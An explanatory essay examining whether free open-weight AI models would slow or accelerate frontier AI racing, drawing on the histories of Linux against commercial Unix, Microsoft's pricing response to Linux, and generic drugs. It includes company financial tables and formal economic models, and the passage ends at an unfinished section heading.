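# Free alternatives in operating systems, browsers and medicines as precedents for AI racing

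## What is a commoditized product, and why are Linux and generic drugs cited in debates about AI racing?

A product is commoditized when it becomes interchangeable with cheap or free alternatives, so its seller can no longer charge much above cost. In the 1990s, Sun, IBM and Hewlett-Packard sold expensive server computers with their own versions of Unix, an operating system (the software that lets other programs use a computer's hardware). Their systems were commoditized when Linux, a similar system that anyone may copy and change for free, became good enough for many of their customers. Brand-name medicines are commoditized when their patents end and other companies can sell generic copies. Regulators approve these copies without requiring the full clinical trials to be repeated, as long as the maker proves that they are bioequivalent to the original, meaning that the same amount of the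 drug reaches the bloodstream at the same rate.

Writers on AI cite Linux and generic drugs because AI models may be turning into commodities too. Anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters of an open-weight model, which are the numbers that determine how it responds. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally keep the parameters of their best models secret and charge for access. They are the incumbents, meaning firms already earning money from a product when a free or cheap alternative arrives.

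The incumbents' response has two parts, frontier investment and racing. Frontier investment is spending to develop products better than any now available, rather than to defend or maintain existing ones. Racing is developing faster, or with less care, than a firm would if it did not fear a rival getting there first. A firm can invest heavily without racing if it has no rival to fear, and it can race even on a shrinking budget by cutting its tests short. The histories of Linux and generic drugs provide far better evidence about investment than about racing, so anyone who reasons from them to AI needs an argument that connects investment to racing.

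### Why a firm may pay to make a product free

Computers, phones and AI services are built from product layers that separate firms can supply, such as the operating system under applications or the AI model under a chatbot. A layer can become free while the layers around it stay profitable. Those layers may even gain, because many of them are complements, products that become more valuable when another gets cheaper or better. Search advertising, for example, becomes more valuable as phones and browsers spread.

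*The Structural Case for Open-Source AI* (Gee, 2026), a memo for investors, traces the deliberate commoditizing of complementary products to Intel in 1995. Intel wanted personal computers to be cheaper so that it would sell more processors. It held about 85 percent of the processor market, so cutting processor prices would have cost it margin on nearly every chip sold. Instead, it entered the motherboard business, where its share was about 15 percent, and priced low. Other board makers had to match the price, while Intel bore the discount only on its own boards. The software writer Joel Spolsky later gave the strategy its usual name, "commoditize the complement".

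Google went further with Android, its phone operating system. It gave the software away and shared advertising revenue with the phone makers and carriers that adopted it, which put the effective price below zero. In AI, Gee's main example is the chip designer Nvidia, which has committed $26 billion to open-weight models. The less a company pays for a model, the more it can spend on chips to run it. Alibaba provides both layers itself. It publishes the weights of its Qwen models and, as *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) points out, charges customers who want Alibaba to host and run them.

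A free product may come from a rich company that profits from other products, rather than from volunteers or a low-cost copier. This makes it harder to measure the effect on research, because incumbents may spend less on developing that kind of product while the company giving it away spends more.

### Two arguments about speed

The argument being tested has three steps. First, open-weight models lower the profit from having the best model, because customers with a free alternative will pay only for the difference in quality. Second, lower profit reduces the stakes of a winner-take-all race, in which the first or best developer gains far more than the runner-up. Third, with less to win, each developer has less reason to hurry, so the race slows.

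Several writers support the first step of the argument. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), Seger and colleagues argued that companies that release their models capture less of the wealth those models produce, and that outside developers who build on them put competitive pressure on the large laboratories. They expected this pressure to be limited because outsiders lack the computing power and money to build cutting-edge models. In July 2026, Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* described the same pressure as a current business risk, since AI becomes more like a commodity if open models prevail, putting pressure on margins at OpenAI and Anthropic. How closely the free models substitute for the paid ones is a separate question.

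For the later steps there is a formal model. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, considers laboratories that each choose how much computing power to put into making models more capable. Earlier arrival improves a laboratory's odds of winning a commercial prize, but it also adds to a risk of catastrophe that all of them share. A laboratory will accept one more month of delay only if the month lowers the cumulative hazard of catastrophe by at least

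N·r + κ·(N − 1)·π

where N is the number of laboratories, r the monthly rate at which they discount the future, κ the strength with which a head start improves the odds of winning, and π the prize's share of the industry's final value. Gan sets the figures so that three racing laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The threshold is then about 8.3 percent a month, of which the contest for the prize supplies 7.5. Halve the prize's share and the threshold drops to 4.5 percent. Halving κ has the same effect on the formula, and for that case Gan calculates that the period stretches from 18 months to about 29.

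The formula also depends on N, the number of laboratories. When a fourth laboratory joins the race in Gan's calculations, the laboratories put as much computing power as they can into research and finish in under 15 months. Under another assumption about how risks add up, each laboratory may slow down as the field grows, but the total risk still rises. Free models could therefore slow the race by shrinking the prize, or speed it up by helping new competitors reach the frontier, and the formula alone does not show which effect is larger.

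Gan finds that if every laboratory published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace they would have chosen jointly, about 69 months. An open-weight release discloses much less, since its developer can withhold the training data, code and method. Gan lists time lags, private research and foreign rivals as reasons why real releases fall short of the ideal. All the figures describe a scenario and are not estimates.

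The rival argument has the same premise, that competitors copy successful products, but the opposite conclusion, that a firm whose current product no longer earns much has to reach the next one sooner. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made this argument in August 2026 in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. He wrote that AI companies absorb each other's innovations within months, yet even a two-month lead is "incredibly valuable" because people want the most advanced model they can get. He concluded that delaying American releases by as little as a month could put the country's lead at risk.

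Some recent behaviour by AI companies fits this pattern. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, a model close to the frontier, and said it would release the weights later. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026), by an economist at Italy's central bank, found that American incumbents responded to R1 with rapid product releases. Those releases are weak evidence about research, since a company can only release quickly what it has already largely built.

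### A worked example

Both arguments can be right, as a hypothetical example shows. An incumbent earns 100 from its product. If it spent 50 on research, it could replace that product with a better one that earns 130.

| Situation (invented figures) | Old product earns | New product would earn | Gain from replacing it | Worth spending 50? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No free rival | 100 | 130 | 30 | No |
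| Free rival, new product protected | 20 | 110 | 90 | Yes |
| Free rival, new product soon copied | 20 | 40 | 20 | No |

In the top row, the incumbent does nothing, although the new product is better and would earn more than the research costs, because most of the 130 would replace money the firm already makes. Economists call this the replacement effect. A firm has less incentive to innovate when its new product would displace its own profitable old one. When a free rival cuts the old product's profit to 20, the firm has little left to displace. If patents, secrecy or the difficulty of copying protect the new product, the gain is 90 and the firm invests. This is the escape-competition effect, in which a firm has more incentive to innovate because its old product now earns little but its next one would be profitable. If the free rival soon copies the new product as well, the gain is only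 20 and the firm does not invest the 50.

In general, a free alternative strengthens the incentive to invest when it takes more profit from the old product than from the new one. In the middle row, the old product loses 80 in profit and the new one loses 20, so the incentive strengthens. In the bottom row, the new product loses 90, more than the old one's 80, so the incentive weakens.

Companies have a reason to race when a competitor might launch the new product first. Suppose the incumbent in the earlier example, which earns 100, would be left with 20 if it didn't launch, because a competitor would. Moving first is now worth 110, so the incumbent spends the 50 for fear of being second. The calming argument is strongest when free copies would limit earnings from the new product to 40, whoever launched it. Moving first would then be worth only 20, less than the 50 it requires, so the incumbent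 would have no reason to hurry.

A firm may also have an incentive to do research but lack the money. A firm earning 20 cannot pay for research costing 50 out of its profits, however promising the research is. It needs funding from lenders, shareholders or another profitable business, and without that it may cut research it would like to do.

### Who draws the parallel, and for what purpose

The open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (24 July 2026) is the most prominent recent use of software history. The United States government was then debating how to respond to Chinese open-weight models, and the signatories urged it not to restrict such models prematurely. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* counted 25 companies and groups as signatories at launch, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta. Google and OpenAI joined within days,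 but Anthropic did not sign.

The letter opens with the open-source programmers of the 1980s, whose shared code now supports most of the internet, but it does not mention Linux by name. The signatories draw conclusions from this history about wider adoption, lower costs, customers' freedom to change supplier and American leadership. They do not claim that open weights would slow anyone down. Their closest statement is that competition "spurs innovation", which would favour the rival argument if it is true of frontier models.

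Zuckerberg had compared AI to Linux in his July 2024 essay *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He wrote that large technology companies had once invested heavily in their own closed versions of Unix, but Linux overtook them after starting out as a cheaper system that developers could modify. He expected AI to develop in the same way. The essay was also about adoption and competition rather than racing, but Zuckerberg did mention research budgets. He argued that Meta did not depend on selling access to models, so releasing them for free did not undercut its ability to pay for research, whereas it would for closed developers.

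Meta, the best-known advocate of the Linux comparison, has since shifted its policy. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence* that the company would have to be careful about what it chose to open. Nolan (2026) reported in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models, as Mark Zuckerberg knocks U.S. ‘restrictions’* that Meta mixed open and proprietary releases over the following year, then returned to open weights in August 2026 with a family of models small enough for a laptop. In October it released a far larger open-weight model under a licence with limited commercial terms, as described in Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). By then Meta also had a more advanced system, Muse Wonder, which it meant to keep proprietary, according to Kitson (2026) in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark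 Open*.

Others use this history to predict where profits will go. *Open-Weight Déjà Vu*, by a former administrator of Sun's Unix machines writing as peteridah, argues that the largest fortunes from Linux went to companies such as Google and Amazon, which no longer had to rent an operating system. Peteridah expects open models to enrich the owners of chips and data centres. Taboga also expects open weights to move profits between layers rather than remove them. Armilla's *The AI Market Will Not Belong to Five Models* raises an objection to the whole comparison: thousands of programmers can each repair a part of Linux, but "nobody submits a patch to a weight file". If that is right, free models will keep up with the frontier only as long as some organisation pays to train new ones.

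The comparison with generic drugs is mostly about prices. Alderson, in *Open weights are quietly closing up*, thinks open models restrain the large developers much as generics restrain drug companies, because many customers would leave if prices rose fivefold overnight. A patent gives a drug company about twenty years to recover its costs, whereas the investor Tunguz (2026) estimates that an AI developer has weeks. In the worked example, a drug company that loses one patent can hope for the middle row with its next drug, while an AI developer may be stuck in the bottom row.

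None of these writers uses Linux or generics to show that free products calm a race. That inference needs evidence about what incumbents did. Research budgets are the most direct evidence, but a company's total can include the upkeep of old products, and it can fall because of a recession as easily as because of a free rival. Release frequency is some evidence of pace, but a firm can ship small changes often. The direction of research shows whether a firm kept trying to improve the commoditized layer or moved its engineers to another. Acquisitions need to be examined separately because a company that buys a new product may report little research of its own. When a firm leaves the market, its spending on the product falls to zero, but the remaining firms may spend more than it ever did.

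## What did the sellers of commercial Unix do when Linux became good enough?

The companies that sold commercial Unix sold whole computers. Sun's servers ran its Solaris operating system on its own SPARC processors, and IBM's ran AIX on its POWER processors. Hewlett-Packard (HP) had HP-UX, and SGI, known for graphics workstations, had IRIX. All these systems descended from one that AT&T's Bell Labs began writing in 1969. *Open Source Standardization* (West and Dedrick, 2001) describes how the main versions of Unix grew apart in their commands and programming interfaces. Customers had to rework software written for one version to use it on another, which made changing supplier expensive.

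During the 1980s a committee of engineers wrote a common set of interfaces, called POSIX, to make it easier to switch between versions of Unix, and the American government began to require it in the computers it bought. POSIX also let outsiders who had never seen AT&T's code write a system that could run Unix software. Linus Torvalds, a Finnish student, announced plans for a free operating system in August 1991. By the end of 1992, he and a loose group of volunteers had the system, Linux, working on ordinary Intel-based PCs. Linux was easier for Unix customers to adopt than any other rival to Unix, because their staff already knew how to run such a system and their programs needed little change.

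### Free software on cheap hardware

The operating system was a small part of what Unix customers paid for. They spent just over $2 billion on Unix licences and maintenance in 2004, according to figures from the research firm IDC in an article quoted by Microsoft. CRN's *Windows Steals Top Server OS Spot From Unix* reported that Unix servers brought in $17.5 billion in 2005. The comparison is rough, because sellers could recover some of their software costs through the price of the machine. But a Unix system would still have been expensive if its seller had cut the licence fee to zero.

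Most of the saving came from the hardware. Linux ran on x86 servers, which use Intel-compatible processors and share many parts with mass-produced PCs. Vaughan-Nichols's *IBM and Linux* quotes Sun's chief competitive officer as putting their price at $1,000 to $2,000. Many early users did not buy from an established company. As of September 1999, customers had built almost 40 percent of installed Linux servers themselves, and another 15 percent were unbranded clones.

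Cheap x86 machines had existed for years before Linux became popular. Linux gave Unix customers a familiar and reliable system for those machines, so they could cheaply replace the whole bundle of processor, server and operating system.

IDC's figures show how long the substitution took. West and Dedrick give IDC's figures for shares of shipments up to 2000. The 2005 shares are CRN's revenue figures divided by IDC's total of $51.3 billion, which is from *Windows Servers Catching Up with Unix* (Redmond Channel Partner, 2006). The later figures are from *Linux Server Revenues Growing Faster Than Windows, Hit $2.4 Billion in 1Q12* (InternetNews) and *Quarterly Server Sales Drop Nearly 4 Percent, IDC Says* (Woodie, 2013).

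| Period | Measure | Unix | Linux | Windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | Shipments | 25% | 0% | 18% |
| 1998 | Shipments | 19% | 16% | 38% |
| 2000 | Shipments | 14% | 27% | 41% |
| 2005 | Revenue | 34% | 11% | 35% |
| Early 2012 | Revenue | 18% | 21% | 50% |
| Third quarter of 2013 | Revenue | 11% | 28% | 50% |

The two halves of the table cannot be read as one series, because Unix servers cost far more than Linux ones and so had a larger share of revenue than of shipments. Total shipments nearly tripled between 1995 and 2000, from 2.2 million to 6.1 million, so Unix shipments rose from about 550,000 to 850,000 even though their share almost halved. In those years companies mostly used Linux for new work, especially running websites and email, rather than to replace machines they already had.

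Businesses replaced their Unix servers later, starting with the smaller machines. *Server Slam* (Burt, 2006) reported that the research firm Gartner saw businesses replacing lower-end Unix-class servers with Linux ones in 2005. By the third quarter of 2013, quarterly revenue from Unix servers had fallen to $1.3 billion, the lowest IDC had recorded.

### Sun spent through its losses

Sun Microsystems depended on Unix more than IBM or HP did, and its accounts give the clearest record of research spending. The figures below come from its *Form 10-K* filings for fiscal 2005 and fiscal 2009, the annual reports it filed with American regulators. Sun's fiscal years ended in June.

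| Fiscal year | Revenue ($m) | Research and development ($m) | Research as share of revenue | Net profit or loss ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 18,250 | 2,016 | 11.0% | 927 |
| 2002 | 12,496 | 1,832 | 14.7% | −587 |
| 2003 | 11,434 | 1,837 | 16.1% | −3,384 |
| 2004 | 11,185 | 1,926 | 17.2% | −388 |
| 2005 | 11,070 | 1,785 | 16.1% | −107 |
| 2006 | 13,068 | 2,046 | 15.7% | −864 |
| 2007 | 13,873 | 2,008 | 14.5% | 473 |
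| 2008 | 13,880 | 1,834 | 13.2% | 403 |
| 2009 | 11,449 | 1,648 | 14.4% | −2,234 |

Sun's revenue fell 39 percent between 2001 and 2004, but its managers protected research, cutting it by only 4 percent while they cut selling and administrative costs by 25 percent. Research rose from 11 to 17 percent of revenue only because revenue fell.

Sun could afford this. It held $7.6 billion in cash and securities in June 2004, more than in 2001, helped by $1.6 billion in settlement income that year, largely from Microsoft. Research spending jumped in 2006, when Sun bought StorageTek and SeeBeyond, which together added about 8,500 employees. A new accounting rule on share-based pay also took effect that year. Research spending then fell in each of the next three years, by about a fifth in total.

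One explanation for Sun's persistence is the escape-competition effect. Its old servers were earning less, so it had more to gain from new ones. Sales of its small servers with chips that handled many tasks at once grew in fiscal 2009, while its total server revenue fell 23 percent. But Sun also had large fixed costs, because a company with its own processor and operating system has to pay for the next version of each, however few computers it sells. Sun's accounts do not separate this upkeep from frontier investment. The company tried to reduce the burden by developing a line of SPARC servers jointly with Fujitsu and, in the spring of 2009, cancelling its own next-generation processor.

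Sun also changed what it charged for. In 2005 it started OpenSolaris, an open-source project built around its Solaris operating system, and it promoted Solaris on x86 machines as well as on its own. Managers hoped that a larger community of users and developers would buy more Sun servers and support. In August 2008 its chief executive, Jonathan Schwartz, still called open source "the accelerant to our growth strategy", according to StorageNewsletter's *Sun* (2008).

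The strategy weakened one reason to buy a Sun computer, because by 2009 IBM, Dell and HP all offered Solaris on their own x86 servers. Sun's server revenue fell from $6.5 billion in fiscal 2007 to $6.3 billion in 2008, and then to $4.8 billion during the financial crisis. In April 2009 Sun agreed to sell itself to the database company Oracle for $9.50 a share. Oracle could pay for Sun's research from its software profits. It kept developing Sun's processors and had new SPARC chips planned for 2013, according to The Register's *IDC* (2012).

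### IBM backed Linux and kept AIX

IBM's chief executive, Louis Gerstner, announced in December 2000 that the company would spend $1 billion on Linux the following year (Wilcox, 2000, *IBM to spend $1 billion on Linux in 2001*). According to LWN, he also questioned whether any company's proprietary Unix would last another three or four years.

IBM told Vaughan-Nichols that the billion dollars covered marketing, sales and advertising as well as development. Analysts pointed out that the division working on Linux also worked on AIX, and IBM would not say how much went to each. IBM's reported research spending across the company fell slightly, from $5.37 billion in 2000 to $5.29 billion in 2001, and was about 6 percent of revenue in both years. IBM may have moved engineers to Linux from other projects or counted work it was already doing.

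IBM did not need to make its money from the operating system. Dataquest reported that Linux machines accounted for only about $350 million of IBM's $14 billion in server revenue, but customers who bought them often bought other things too. The drug-research company MDS Proteomics spent half of a multimillion-dollar Linux deal on IBM's consulting and software. Services were already IBM's largest business in 2001, with $35 billion in revenue against $33 billion for hardware. Bill Zeitler, the head of IBM's server group, said that sales had repaid most of the billion-dollar investment within a year, though the IDC analyst Dan Kusnetzky was sceptical of IBM's figures (Shankland, 2002).

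Meanwhile, IBM kept improving AIX, its own Unix and the kind of product whose future Gerstner had doubted. Sales of its Unix servers grew 14 percent in 2005, to $3.83 billion, according to IT Jungle's *A Little More Insight into IBM's Server Sales in Q4 and 2005*. That year IBM became the largest Unix seller, with 32 percent of the market to HP's 30 percent and Sun's 26 percent, according to *Windows bumps Unix as top server OS* (2007). In the third quarter of 2012, worldwide Unix sales fell 14 percent, but The Register reported that IBM's AIX sales grew slightly.

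For about a decade, IBM grew in the shrinking commercial Unix market by taking customers from weaker sellers. But in the third quarter of 2013, its server revenue fell 19 percent, largely because demand for its Unix machines had weakened.

IBM's research budget has since grown, before adjusting for inflation, to more than $8.3 billion in 2025. By then IBM described itself as a software-led company, and its main platforms were cloud computing, AI, mainframes and quantum computing, so the total is a poor guide to its spending on Unix.

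### HP and SGI

HP ran HP-UX on Itanium, an Intel processor, so its Unix business depended on Intel continuing to make the chip and on other companies writing software for it. After buying Sun, Oracle stopped writing software for Itanium, and HP sued. HP accused Oracle of trying to push customers towards its own SPARC servers, according to eWeek's *Windows Server Sales Flat in Q1, Compared With Linux Models*. By late 2012 Oracle had committed to supporting Itanium again and Intel had released a new version of the chip, but HP's Unix sales were still falling quickly.

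HP could turn to its other server business, which sold the cheap x86 machines that replaced its expensive hardware. In the third quarter of 2013 it overtook IBM as the largest server maker, and IDC's *Worldwide Server Market Revenues Decline 3.7 Third Quarter* attributed HP's growth to x86 machines. HP's research budget also covered printers and PCs, so neither the total nor its share of revenue would show what HP spent on Unix. HP's sales moved towards x86 servers, and its engineers may have too, but the sales figures alone cannot establish that.

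SGI is the weakest of the four cases as evidence about research, because its failure does not show whether it first raised its research spending to save itself or reduced that spending. SGI lost business directly to Linux. The animation studio Pixar had made *Toy Story 2* and *Monsters, Inc.* on SGI machines, and in January 2002 Zeitler said that Pixar was replacing them with IBM workstations running Linux. Kusnetzky ranked SGI with HP, just behind IBM, for its own support of Linux, but SGI still filed for bankruptcy protection in 2006 and again in 2009.

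### Who paid for Linux

Linux began with volunteers, and West and Dedrick asked in 2001 who would keep investing in a system nobody could own. Small companies such as Red Hat sold packaged copies and technical support. From about 1998, much larger firms backed Linux too. Their customers were asking for it, and a shared system could save the firms part of the cost of developing their own without making them dependent on a competitor. IBM, HP and Intel also wanted an alternative to Microsoft, and IBM and HP hoped to catch up with Sun in internet servers.

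IBM, HP, Intel, NEC and 15 other companies together put more than $20 million into a laboratory that worked on Linux for large businesses. IBM had more than 1,500 Linux developers of its own by 2003, according to eWeek.

A larger sample suggests that what a firm already sold affected its willingness to release open-source products. In *Firm Assets and Investments in Open Source Software Products*, Fosfuri, Giarratana and Luzzi (2005) collected announcements from 461 companies that released such products between 1995 and 2003. Companies with a strong position in the hardware market released more of them, while those with a strong position in proprietary software released fewer. The software pattern was clearer for operating systems than for applications. The economists suggest that software sellers feared displacing their own products (the replacement effect). The study counts product releases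 rather than research spending, and hardware companies may have differed from software companies in other ways that affected the result.

Cloud companies, which rent out computing over the internet, later became a large part of the server market. By 2013 Google, Amazon, Facebook and Rackspace were buying servers directly from contract manufacturers, bypassing IBM and HP. Woodie reported that these direct sales had grown 45 percent in a year and made up 14 percent of all servers shipped. A cloud company needs a good operating system but does not sell one, so it has the same reason as a hardware maker to share the cost of developing it. Google and other cloud companies now employ developers to work on the kernel, the core of Linux.

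West and Dedrick had warned that a standard nobody could profit from might attract too little investment. Linux avoided this problem because companies funded it with their profits from complementary products and services.

### How much of the decline was due to Linux?

In Sun's worst year, which ended in June 2002, its revenue fell by $5.8 billion, or almost a third. The collapse of the internet boom was a more obvious cause than Linux. IBM told shareholders that the whole information technology industry had shrunk in 2001 for the first time in nearly a decade. Linux's share of server shipments had risen by only two percentage points in 2000, far too little to explain such a sudden fall in revenue.

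The years after the crash are better evidence of substitution, because Sun's sales did not recover with the market. Worldwide server revenue grew more than 4 percent in 2005, but Sun's Unix revenue fell 10 percent. Sun said its difficulty that year was partly due to customers moving from large data-centre servers to entry-level ones, which fits a shift to cheap x86 machines.

Sun lost about $0.5 billion of Unix revenue in 2005, and IBM's Unix line gained almost as much, according to separate estimates. Some of Sun's customers had probably switched to another Unix seller rather than to Linux.

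Windows ran on the same cheap hardware as Linux and earned three times as much server revenue in 2005. Sun's annual report for that year listed Windows and Intel machines among its competition, but not Linux. Without Linux, Microsoft's growing server business would probably have taken some of the customers who chose Linux. But an analyst quoted by LinuxInsider thought Linux had taken more of the market from Unix than from Windows, as one would expect when Unix customers could switch to it so easily.

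The effect of cloud computing is harder to separate from that of Linux. A business that rents computing power stops buying servers of any kind, so the Unix sellers would have lost some sales whatever system the cloud companies used. But those companies built their services largely on Linux, which they could install on any number of machines without paying for a licence.

The evidence supports the claim that Linux and x86 hardware together took the lower end of the Unix market and later much of the rest. It links Linux less clearly to cuts in research spending. Sun attributed its 2005 research cut to a general cost-reduction programme, and its largest cut, in 2009, came during a recession. Every major Unix seller faced Linux at about the same time, so there is no unaffected company to compare with Sun to estimate what it would have spent on research without Linux.

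## How did Microsoft compete with a server system priced at zero?

Microsoft sold software rather than computers. Windows Server ran on the same cheap x86 machines as Linux, so Linux lacked the hardware price advantage it had held over Sun. Microsoft's experience therefore shows more directly than that of the Unix sellers whether a company can charge for an operating system while a rival gives one away.

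In February 2004 Microsoft's finance chief, John Connors, and its head of platform strategy, Martin Taylor, said that Linux did not immediately threaten the company's existing business. Helm (2004) reported in *Connors, Strategist Take on Linux* that they thought it might slow growth, mainly in servers and in developing countries.

### Cheaper editions and "Get the Facts"

Microsoft cut prices for the customers most likely to choose Linux. Many of them ran websites, and in 2003 Microsoft introduced a Web Edition of Windows Server at $399, when the Standard Edition cost $999. Bekker (2003) reported in *Prices Same or Lower for Windows Server 2003* that most other editions would cost the same as their predecessors. The Web Edition supported only two processors and 2 gigabytes of memory, and customers could use it only as a web server. These limits kept other customers from switching to it.

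Later that year Microsoft priced the basic edition of its small-business package at $599, again to compete with Linux, according to OSNews' *Windows Small Business Server Priced to Beat Linux*. It also gave away a small version of its SQL Server database, which Burton Group's *Open Source Software* lists among the effects of open-source competition on pricing. None of this required much new research. For example, the Web Edition had no server features that the other editions lacked, as Directions on Microsoft (2003) pointed out.

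In mid-2003 Microsoft also launched a marketing campaign called "Get the Facts", according to Webster (2005) in *InfoWorld*. Its main claim was that Windows had a lower total cost of ownership than Linux, counting staff, support and downtime as well as the licence. eWeek's *Get The FUD* (2004), a hostile opinion column, says the first report on the campaign's website was a 2002 IDC study that Microsoft had sponsored. Britain's advertising regulator ordered Microsoft to withdraw one advertisement, according to InternetNews' *Microsoft Updates ‘Get the Facts’ on Linux*. In 2005 Microsoft extended the campaign to reliability, with another study it had commissioned.

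Microsoft improved its server products too. Windows Server 2003 came with new web-server software, and the company planned major updates to its database and programming tools for the 2006 fiscal year. But these products also faced competition from Unix sellers, IBM and Oracle, so the improvements were not necessarily a response to Linux.

### Server revenue and research spending

The figures below come from Microsoft's *Form 10-K for the Fiscal Year Ended June 30, 2005* (2005). The Server and Tools division sold Windows Server, databases, programming tools and consulting. The last column subtracts stock-based pay from the research total.

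| Fiscal year | Server and Tools revenue ($bn) | Server and Tools operating profit ($bn) | Company research ($bn) | Company research without stock-based pay ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 7.19 | 1.16 | 6.60 | 4.64 |
| 2004 | 8.54 | 1.42 | 7.78 | 4.66 |
| 2005 | 9.89 | 3.26 | 6.18 | 4.94 |

Microsoft's server revenue grew 37 percent in two years. Excluding stock-based pay, its research spending rose about 6 percent in 2005. Reported research spending fell by a fifth that year because the stock-based pay included in it fell by $1.9 billion. Part of that drop occurred because a one-off programme that let employees transfer their stock options to a bank had raised the 2004 figure. Microsoft had also begun granting employees shares instead of options. Lower stock-based pay also accounts for more than half of the jump in server profit in 2005.

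As Linux spread, Microsoft's research spending excluding stock-based pay grew 7 percent over the two years, while its revenue grew 24 percent.

These totals do not show how much Microsoft spent responding to Linux, because they also include research on Office, the Xbox games console and internet search. The server division's own results would not show it either, since much of the engineering for Windows belonged to the division that sold the desktop version. Microsoft warned investors not to treat its divisions as separate businesses.

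Linux had not yet taken much from Microsoft. The company estimated that its share of new server systems held steady in fiscal 2005. Its sales chief, Kevin Johnson, argued that Windows and Linux were both taking share from Unix and Novell's NetWare rather than from each other (Channel Insider, *Microsoft Sales Chief Facts Show That Windows Trumps Linux*). Microsoft's accounts for these years therefore describe a business that was growing while it faced a free rival, so they offer little evidence of what a company does when a free rival destroys its profits.

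Microsoft later found a way to earn money from Linux. In 2012 its cloud service, Azure, began offering Linux machines alongside Windows ones. Microsoft could then charge customers for computing power even if they chose Linux, so Linux complemented Azure while still competing with Windows.

### When can a paid product survive a free one?

Casadesus-Masanell and Ghemawat (2006), in *Dynamic Mixed Duopoly*, built a mathematical model of the competition between Windows and Linux. In their model, Microsoft sets the price of Windows to maximize its profit over time, while Linux is always free. Each system becomes more valuable as more people use it, because users report faults and other companies write more software for it.

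In each period a new group of customers arrives. A share q buys Windows and the rest install Linux. Existing users drop out at a rate δ, so the two user bases, W and L, change as follows:

change in W = q − δW

change in L = (1 − q) − δL

The value of each system depends on Windows' lead, y = W − σL. The economists set σ above 1 because they assume that a Linux user improves Linux more than a Windows user improves Windows. As y rises, Windows becomes more valuable and Linux becomes less valuable.

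Customers also differ in how much they care about having a good system. If x runs from 0 for the keenest customer to 1 for the least interested, Windows is worth a_W(y)·(1 − x) to a customer and Linux is worth a_L(y)·(1 − x). A customer buys Windows if its extra value exceeds its price. To sell to a share q of the new customers, Microsoft must therefore charge

p = [a_W(y) − a_L(y)]·(1 − q)

A high price earns more now but sends customers to Linux, which makes Linux better and Windows worse. A low price protects the lead.

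Whether Windows can survive depends on y*, the lead at which the two systems are equally valuable. If Microsoft gave Windows away and won every new customer, its lead would approach 1/δ. Provided that it starts ahead, Windows can survive if

y* < 1/δ

If y* is larger than 1/δ, users drop out too quickly for Microsoft to keep a large enough lead at any price, and Linux drives Windows out.

Suppose, with invented figures, that δ is 0.2, σ is 2 and y* is 1. The largest possible lead is 5, so Windows can survive. But if Microsoft set the price that maximized each period's profit, it would sell to half the new customers. Both user bases would settle at 2.5 and y at −2.5, below the 1 that Windows needs, so in the model Microsoft has to charge less to survive.

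The survival condition does not contain σ. However quickly Linux learns, Microsoft can keep its lead by pricing low enough to leave Linux few users. The economists took this as a challenge to the belief that a large community of volunteers must eventually win. Survival can still be unprofitable, though. The equations imply that the price at which a lead of y holds steady is

p = [a_W(y) − a_L(y)]·(1 − δy)/(1 + σ)

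As σ grows, this price falls towards zero. Casadesus-Masanell and Ghemawat acknowledge that a fixed development cost in each period would make Microsoft more likely to leave the market. Their model also leaves out research decisions, since both products improve automatically with use. It therefore explains how a paid product can keep its customers, but not whether its owner would keep investing in it.

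In this model, piracy helps Windows. People who copy it illegally pay nothing, but they add to the Windows user base, and some of them would otherwise have used Linux. The economists compared server shipments in 45 countries in 2001. Where the piracy rate was 10 percentage points higher, there was about one fewer Linux shipment for every 100 Windows shipments. The estimate was weakly significant (p = 0.09) and controlled only for income per head.

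Large buyers can overturn the survival result. Suppose a government commits a share ε of new customers to Linux who would otherwise have bought Windows. Microsoft can no longer win everyone by cutting its price, and the survival condition becomes

y* < [1 − ε(1 + σ)]/δ

With the same invented figures, Linux drives Windows out once ε exceeds about 27 percent. σ now matters because the committed buyers guarantee Linux users to learn from. In a smaller sample of 22 countries, those where government organizations promoted open-source software had about three more Linux shipments for every 100 Windows shipments. All ten promoting countries belonged to the European Union, so other shared traits may explain part of the difference.

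Buyers who think ahead may still favour Windows, because they will pay more for it today if they expect it to remain better. This gives Microsoft a reason to influence their expectations, and the economists interpret its public comparisons of Windows and Linux as an attempt to do so.

### Why a zero price did not win every customer

*Network Effects, Switching Costs, and Underlying Preferences in Operating Systems for Servers* (Hong and Rezende, 2006) studied the choices of individual workplaces. It used an annual survey of more than 100,000 American workplaces, such as offices, factories and schools, from 2000 to 2004.

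Few workplaces with servers switched directly between Windows and Linux. In an average year, 69 percent kept using Windows and less than 3 percent stopped using it. Only 0.14 percent dropped Windows and adopted Linux in the same year, while 0.21 percent did the reverse. About 1 percent replaced another system, such as Unix, with Windows, and 0.3 percent replaced such a system with Linux. These figures support Johnson's account, although they count workplaces rather than servers.

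A workplace might keep the same system because switching would be expensive or because its staff prefer it. To separate these explanations, Hong and Rezende used a statistical method that allows each workplace to have a lasting preference that the survey does not record. In the information industry between 2000 and 2002, allowing for such preferences reduced the estimated effect of having used a system the year before from 2.16 to 1.41 for Windows and from 2.64 to 1.03 for Linux. These figures are coefficients from a model of choice, so they indicate relative strength rather than dollar amounts. Both switching costs and preferences mattered, and studies that ignore preferences can greatly exaggerate the cost of switching.

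The share of loyalty to Windows that came from switching costs varied by industry, and in medical workplaces it was more than half. But having Windows on some servers did not clearly discourage a workplace from adopting Linux, perhaps because it could put Linux on a new web server and leave its other machines unchanged. Switching costs protected Microsoft's existing sales better than its future ones, which fits Connors and Taylor's concern about growth.

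Hong and Rezende found no significant sign that using Windows on desktop computers led workplaces to choose it for servers. This does not contradict Casadesus-Masanell and Ghemawat, whose model is about the total number of people using each server system.

### Who invests more when the platform is free?

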